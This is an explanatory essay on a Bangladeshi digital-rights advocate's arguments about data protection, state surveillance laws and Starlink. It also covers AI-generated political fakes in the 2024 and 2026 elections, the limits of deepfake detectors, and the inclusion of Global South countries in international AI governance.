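A data protection law could have limited both the state and companies, but Diya argued in her January 2024 privacy essay that the draft at the time would fail to do so. The draft combined provisions from European Union, Indian and Singaporean laws and fitted them onto Bangladesh's existing institutions. She found its consent rules arbitrary and its complaint system weak, and objected that it gave the state access to data without procedural safeguards, much as the Cyber Security Act did.

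A country can reasonably borrow foreign rules, but European data protection relies on independent regulators, and copying the text does not create them. Diya's more serious objection was to sections 33 and 34. She wrote that, read together, they implied that government bodies did not have the same duty of care for personal data as private firms.

The national ID leaks show why this mattered. In 2023 a government website exposed the personal information of more than 500,000 citizens, according to Diya. The government blamed weak web applications and poor security at some of its organisations. A few months later anyone could search ID data through a Telegram bot. An official at the Election Commission, which ran the database, confirmed that 174 organisations had access to the server, and a weakness at any of them could expose the rest. Before the leaks, the home minister had said the database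 was moving to his ministry, arguing that most countries kept such records more securely under the executive. A law confirmed the move in September 2023. Two months later WIRED reported that the NTMC, part of that ministry, had left millions of ID records and other sensitive data exposed online.

Diya tells the story of a woman she calls Marium Akter, who registered for a smart ID card after an official promised that it would protect her from fraud. Weeks later, a man began calling her at midnight. He knew some of her ID details, demanded money and threatened to accuse her of a crime. She suspected that police and local officials were involved, so she didn't know whom to ask for help, and she disconnected her phone.

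There is no proof that the caller got her details from one of the reported leaks. If he did, the draft law would have given her a claim against a bank that had lost the records. Sections 33 and 34 would have weakened her claim if a ministry had lost them, even though the state held more of her data than any bank and she had little choice about handing it over.

### Starlink and internet shutdowns

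Diya made a related argument about Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, which began operating in Bangladesh in May 2025. The interim government presented it as a safeguard against internet shutdowns, after at least 17 under Hasina. *Debunking the Starlink paradox in Bangladesh*, which Diya wrote with Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, argues that the state could still switch it off. Starlink needs a licence and radio frequencies from the government, and its licence reportedly requires it to send traffic through local gateways that the government controls, where officials could cut the connection.

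The licence is not public, so part of this relies on press reports. But a government guideline kept the power to cut off satellite internet, as The Daily Star's *CA’s special assistant’s Facebook post and our follow-up* explains.

The two writers also warned that Starlink would be too expensive for the rural and poor people it was meant to connect, and that it might drive out local internet providers. They were right about the price. Haque (2026), in *Starlink Subs Reach 5,000 in BD*, reports from the regulator's data that Starlink had just over 5,000 customers after a year, most of them corporate. With so few customers, its threat to local providers looks small so far. The writers' last worry was that Bangladesh would come to depend on a foreign company. This is compatible with their complaint about government control, because either Dhaka or Musk could cut the connection.

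### What became of her proposals

In *Beyond the Shadows*, Diya asked the interim government to start over on the data protection law, with experts and public consultation, and to remove provisions that widened police access or forced companies to store data inside the country. She wanted stricter rules for public bodies that hold sensitive data and a review of contracts with spyware suppliers. She also called for narrow interception laws, independent judicial oversight, limits on what agencies collect and how long they keep it, and a remedy for people whose data they misuse.

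The interim government rewrote the laws, but with little of the consultation she had asked for. In February 2025, her institute and five other groups complained in Human Rights Watch's *Joint Statement on Emerging Digital Laws in Bangladesh* that officials were rushing the cyber and data laws. By the end of that year the government had issued ordinances on cyber security, personal data, data management and telecommunications.

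The telecommunications ordinance came closest to what she wanted, at least in draft. The November 2025 version would have dismantled the NTMC and made unauthorised interception a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. A new central platform would have acted only on the order of a court or an independent council that included two retired judges, according to Daily Dhaka Times' *Bangladesh Proposes Major Surveillance Reform*.

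The version that the cabinet approved on 25 December was weaker. The government reportedly dropped the plan to dissolve the NTMC and created another body, the Centre for Information Support, with broad surveillance powers. The home secretary would now chair the council, so a senior official from the ministry that ran the NTMC would oversee interception. These details come from the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on Digital Policy Reforms in Bangladesh*, which relied on press reports because the government had not published the final text. The initiative welcomed one change, a formal ban on internet shutdowns.

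It also criticized the data ordinance, which let the state process personal data on sweeping grounds such as national security and exempted much of public administration from its main duties. Diya had made a similar objection to sections 33 and 34 two years earlier. Her institute belongs to the initiative, but so do Google and Meta, which have their own reasons to dislike strict data laws. The initiative also complained that companies could face criminal liability for technical breaches.

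The initiative said the ordinance required companies to store some classes of data in Bangladesh, but the government said in DigiBanglaTech's *Clarification and Further Engagement on PDPO and NDGO* that it had removed such requirements. The government may have dropped a general rule and kept one for data it classified as sensitive.

To keep the ordinances in force, the BNP government elected in February 2026 had to get them through parliament. In their March letter, the nine groups asked the government not to adopt the data and telecommunications ordinances as they stood. They objected partly because a new data authority would run data systems, regulate them and hear complaints about them. Someone in Marium's position might then have to complain to the body that had lost her records.

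Parliament passed the telecommunications bill on 9 April and the cyber security bill the next day, both by voice vote. Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb, who ran digital policy under the interim government, defended the package in DigiBanglaTech's *Cyber Security Statute Strengthened* (2026). He said companies now need consent to process personal data and citizens can sue the government over breaches. But he conceded that the new government had widened agencies' access under the telecom surveillance provisions and, under pressure from platforms, had dropped criminal penalties for large-scale data fraud. Because he helped write the laws, his concessions are more believable than his praise.

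Eight rights groups, including Diya's institute, took a similar view of the telecommunications act. The act removed many of the interim ordinance's provisions on accountability and oversight but kept broad interception powers, according to CADE's *Human rights groups urge Bangladesh to reform surveillance laws*. The groups also objected to the exemptions in the new Personal Data Protection Act and called for judges to authorise surveillance, much as Diya had proposed in 2024.

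The interim government replaced the speech law, the Cyber Security Act 2023, with an ordinance, which parliament turned into an act in April 2026. (English texts call the new act both the Cyber Security Act and the Cyber Protection Act.) In September the government proposed amendments under which people could be jailed for up to ten years for publishing rumours or disinformation online, but the draft did not clearly define "rumour". The government consulted selected media professionals, then put the draft online on 14 September with little more than a week for comments, according to Front Line Defenders' *Draft Cyber Protection (Amendment) Act 2026 poses serious risk*.

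The mob attacks on two newspapers in December 2025 give a government a fair argument for acting against online incitement. A ten-year sentence for spreading rumours goes well beyond that, and could imprison a journalist for a report that officials deny. On 23 November 2026 Amnesty International criticised a newer draft, which would let government agencies block or remove content in broad categories that international human rights law does not recognise as grounds for restricting speech.

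## What does she say about generative AI in elections and about who writes the rules for AI?

In December 2023, a few weeks before Bangladesh voted, Diya told the Financial Times that AI-made fakes worried her less than the excuse they gave politicians to dismiss real recordings as fake. Parkin's *Deepfakes for $24 a month* (2023), which quotes her, also describes how cheaply people in Bangladesh were already making political videos with generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, pictures, sound or video.

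The Los Angeles company HeyGen let customers make clips with AI-generated presenters for as little as $24 a month. One presenter, "Edward", appeared as a news anchor and accused American diplomats of interfering in the election. Another video showed Tarique Rahman, then an exiled opposition leader and now prime minister, suggesting that his party, the BNP, keep quiet about Gaza to avoid displeasing the United States. This could have ruined his standing with Bangladeshi voters. Diya's institute and Witness, a nonprofit that helps people use technology to defend human rights, both judged the video likely AI-made. A BNP official said Meta mostly ignored the party's requests to remove such material. Meta took down the Rahman video after the Financial Times asked about it.

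### Why detectors fail

Diya told WIRED in 2024 that many more tools were available for making AI-generated media than for detecting it. Developers trained the early detectors mostly on American English and Western faces. Sam Gregory of Witness said most tools could offer only 85 to 90% confidence. That confidence falls sharply for clips from countries like Bangladesh or Senegal. Cheap phones take poorer pictures than those in the training data, and apps compress videos again when people share them. Detectors can mistake the resulting flaws for traces of AI.

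Diya worried that researchers using these detection tools would overcount AI fakes and encourage legislators to crack down on imaginary problems. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 misleading posts include 20 deepfakes, and that a detector classifies 90% of posts correctly. It would catch 18 of the deepfakes but also flag 98 of the other 980 posts. The researcher would report 116 deepfakes, almost six times the true number. If the detector were right only 70% of the time, the count would be 308.

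A newsroom that distrusts the free tools can send a clip to specialists, but Diya said they took at least a few weeks to give a confident answer and that the damage was done by then. Richard Ngamita, whose group Thraets tracks digital threats in Africa, has had to send clips to a European university. Witness launched a rapid response service for journalists and fact-checkers in 2023, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five real-world failures expose need for effective detection of AI-generated media*, but Gregory told WIRED that the service already struggled to answer as fast as reporters needed.

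Diya would rather see more of the money go to news outlets and civil society groups that people trust. This is a reasonable priority, since a correction only helps if people believe whoever issues it. But those outlets also need to know whether a clip is real, which is hard without better detectors.

Less evidence supports her fear of false denials. In an Indian example from the Financial Times, a politician dismissed a leaked recording about corruption in his party as fake, and fact-checkers rejected his claim. In the best-documented Bangladeshi cases, people instead mistook fakes for real. This may partly reflect what fact-checkers look for, because a false denial leaves no viral video to count.

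### The elections of 2024 and 2026

On the morning of the January 2024 vote, a video went viral in which Abdullah Nahid Nigar, an independent candidate in the constituency of Gaibandha-1, appeared to withdraw from the race. It confused many voters, according to Prothom Alo's *Deepfake and cheapfake fears in elections, 10 tactics used more*, though "confused" could mean anything from a moment's doubt to a lost vote. A fake like this only has to be believed until the polls close, so a detector that takes weeks is useless against it. The national result was hardly at stake, since it was already clear which party would win the most seats.

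In her February 2024 article on cheapfakes, Diya wrote that these cruder fakes featured in nearly half of the false and misleading material around the election, and deepfakes in less than 2%. She therefore doubted that generative AI would matter as much in that year's elections in the Global South as headlines suggested. But these percentages don't show how many people saw each item, and a single video on polling day can have more effect than many older clips.

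Two years later, ordinary party supporters were making AI videos. In *GenAI Storms Bangladesh's Pre-Election Campaigns*, Toma describes clips made with Veo 3, Google's video generator, in which an interviewer stops people in the street and asks how they will vote. In one, an AI-generated woman whose dress and the vermilion in her hair parting suggest that she is Hindu picks the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami.

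Toma works for the fact-checking group Dismislab, which also found 35 AI-made or AI-edited videos on one Facebook page, Uttarbanga Television. The page used to post charity appeals and motivational content and turned to politics only days after the election schedule came out, according to Jago News. Seven administrators ran it from inside Bangladesh. One of its videos showed a woman who closely resembled a garment worker maimed in the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building. The video had nearly a million views and more than 21,000 shares by the time Prothom Alo published *AI-generated videos spread disinformation online, authorities yet to act*.

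Other fakes could harm people regardless of who won the election. A few days after a gunman shot the activist Osman Hadi in Dhaka in December 2025, an AI-generated photograph appeared to show the alleged shooter sitting with another man, according to Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026). IANS's *AI‑generated deception widely used to shape Bangladesh election outcomes* says the nonprofit Activate Rights reported explicit AI images of women candidates, as well as fakes in which invented members of minorities said they would be in danger unless people voted for a particular party. Diya had warned in 2024 that manipulated media might harm women and gender-diverse candidates most.

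It seems clear that AI fakes had become more common, though nobody has measured the increase. The Daily Star found nearly 97 AI-made items on Facebook before the 2026 vote, according to Global Voices' *The social media battlefield* (2026), but that figure can't be compared with Diya's percentages for 2024. Many false claims didn't need AI. Malay Mail (2026) reported that an American think tank tracked more than 700,000 posts on X that alleged a "Hindu genocide" in Bangladesh between August 2024 and January 2026, and that the think tank said over 90% of this content came from India.

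In 2023 Google and Meta announced that campaigns would have to disclose digitally altered political adverts. Diya predicted that this would do little in countries like Bangladesh, where adverts are a smaller part of political communication, and her prediction has held up well. The videos that Dismislab studied came from supporters and from a page made to look like a television station's, so a rule about campaign adverts would probably have missed most of them. Bangladesh's own election rules did forbid using AI to mislead voters, but Prothom Alo reported in January that the authorities had yet to act.

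None of these figures shows how many votes changed. According to The Daily Star's *They look like voters. They're AI*, a video attacking Rahman drew millions of views, and some viewers condemned him while others suggested that it looked AI-made. His party won, so the fakes against it weren't decisive, but it may have lost some votes because of them. To find out, researchers would have to show such videos to one group of voters and not to another, then compare how the two groups meant to vote.

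### Her case about who makes the rules

Diya spoke about international rule-making at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting, in Riyadh in December 2024. She discussed digital governance in general and mentioned AI only once, to say that nobody should expect indigenous communities to contribute language data for free. Most of what she said also applies to AI.

Internet policy has long relied on the multistakeholder model, in which governments, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss rules together. Diya wanted to preserve it but said it made many people in the Global South feel excluded, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #12 Ensuring an Inclusive and Rights-Respecting Digital Future*. People need money, knowledge and contacts to get into the discussions. A small organisation whose country also faces food shortages or climate change then struggles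 to follow talks in New York and Geneva. She wanted deliberate spending on people's ability to take part, starting at the grassroots. In her closing remarks, which the Internet Governance Forum (2024) captioned, she said this support should include governments, so that poorer countries could arrive with "collective bargaining power".

According to CADE, her institute asked the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance to support regional units that would audit AI systems, and to make developers disclose failure rates by language and gender. A fact-checker in Dhaka could then see how often a detector fails in Bangla before relying on it. The institute also asked for interpreters, funding for grassroots groups to attend, and a way to track whether the promises made there are kept.

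The institute belongs to the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), whose 25 members, including groups from Brazil, West Africa and Indonesia, sent the UN a joint submission. Working through a coalition lets a small organisation take part without following every meeting itself, though the members have to agree on what to ask for.

### Who attended and who signed

The number of countries taking part in the AI summits has grown quickly. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union backed the Bletchley Declaration, and six months later 27 countries and the EU backed the ministers' statement in Seoul. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) counts 61 signatories in Paris in 2025 and 88 in New Delhi in February 2026.

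The New Delhi summit was the first in the Global South, but only 11 African countries endorsed its declaration, according to CIPESA's *India AI Impact Summit*. They made up one in eight signatories, though Africa has more than a quarter of the UN's members. Only two African heads of state came, from Mauritius and Seychelles. Civil society also could not attend on the day that India's prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives, according to Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits*.

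The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, presents the New Delhi summit as an example of how to put poorer countries' needs at the centre of the agenda in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026). But Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* describes it as largely a continuation of the Paris summit, and argues that governments gain little real independence by building on private AI systems they can't audit.

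The UN's Global Dialogue came closer to including every government. Delegations from 163 of the UN's 193 member states met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) found it striking that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. The share is less impressive than it sounds, because more than three-quarters of the world's people live on those two continents, and Asia includes rich countries such as Japan.

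The Dialogue also has no power to enforce anything, and the United States stayed away. Aneja and Gupta add that domestic surveillance was largely missing from the discussions. Poggiali and Itodo (2026), in *Why We Should All Be Worried About AI in Elections*, complain that delegates paid little attention to elections. Surveillance and elections are two of the subjects Diya cares about most. A forum open to all governments has to include the many that would rather not discuss either.

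### The case for smaller forums

A small group can usually agree faster than a large one, especially if its members already think alike. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models, so an agreement between those two governments could cover most of the systems that might cause a worldwide catastrophe. Bangladesh's signature would add little. Waiting for 193 governments to agree on how to test a model could mean testing it long after its release.

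The history of the summits gives this argument some support. AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* describes how the summits' focus shifted from safety to action and then to impact. Research ICT Africa reports that observers thought the Paris declaration had notably fewer concrete results, and that Britain and the United States both rejected it. But wider membership may not be the cause, because the American government changed between Seoul and Paris, and that alone might explain much of the difference.

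The governments in a small forum also choose which problems to ignore. Those worried about AI-designed weapons have little reason to discuss fake videos in Bangla, even though companies in Los Angeles and Tel Aviv supplied tools for the Bangladeshi fakes of 2023. Claire Melamed of the United Nations Foundation told Devex's *Mind the AI gap* that more than 100 countries have no place in groups such as the G7 and G20. She wants the UN to lead because every government can take part there.

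Countries outside the small group may also have to live with its decisions. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Pakistan backed calls to pace the development of the most advanced AI but warned that this "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Perhaps the countries that build these models should agree on how to test them, while a wider group has a say in who gets access. That would keep most of the speed where it matters, but it depends on powerful countries listening to a body that can't compel them.

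### Does a government's seat give its citizens a voice?

In December 2023, Hasina's government represented Bangladesh in international forums. It was arresting thousands of opposition leaders and activists, and pro-government news outlets were promoting AI-made disinformation. More bargaining power for that government might have won Bangladesh better access to technology, but it would hardly have helped the people under government surveillance. Diya's wish to strengthen governments is therefore in tension with her criticism of state surveillance, unless other Bangladeshis gain influence too.

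In Riyadh, she said that differences within countries matter as well as those between them. Even in meetings meant to include everyone, she often saw more men than women, and she said the forum's national and regional branches could become politicised and leave women behind. At the same session, Fiona Alexander, a former American official now at American University, argued that UN negotiations in New York would always shut out people who don't represent governments, and she wanted campaigners to put more effort into national and local bodies. Diya agreed that local networks were a real opportunity to influence international talks, but by her account many of them need fixing first.

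Campaigners don't automatically speak for citizens either. Adeboye Adegoke of Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights group, told the session that organisations like his should consult their communities at home, so that they bring more than their own opinions. The same applies to Diya's institute, which nobody elected. A Nepali campaigner went to the Geneva Dialogue with support from a project co-run by the Global Network Initiative, whose members include Google and Meta, according to the initiative's *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?* Few people from small organisations could attend without such support, but it also gives the funders some influence over who does. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, according to eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026).
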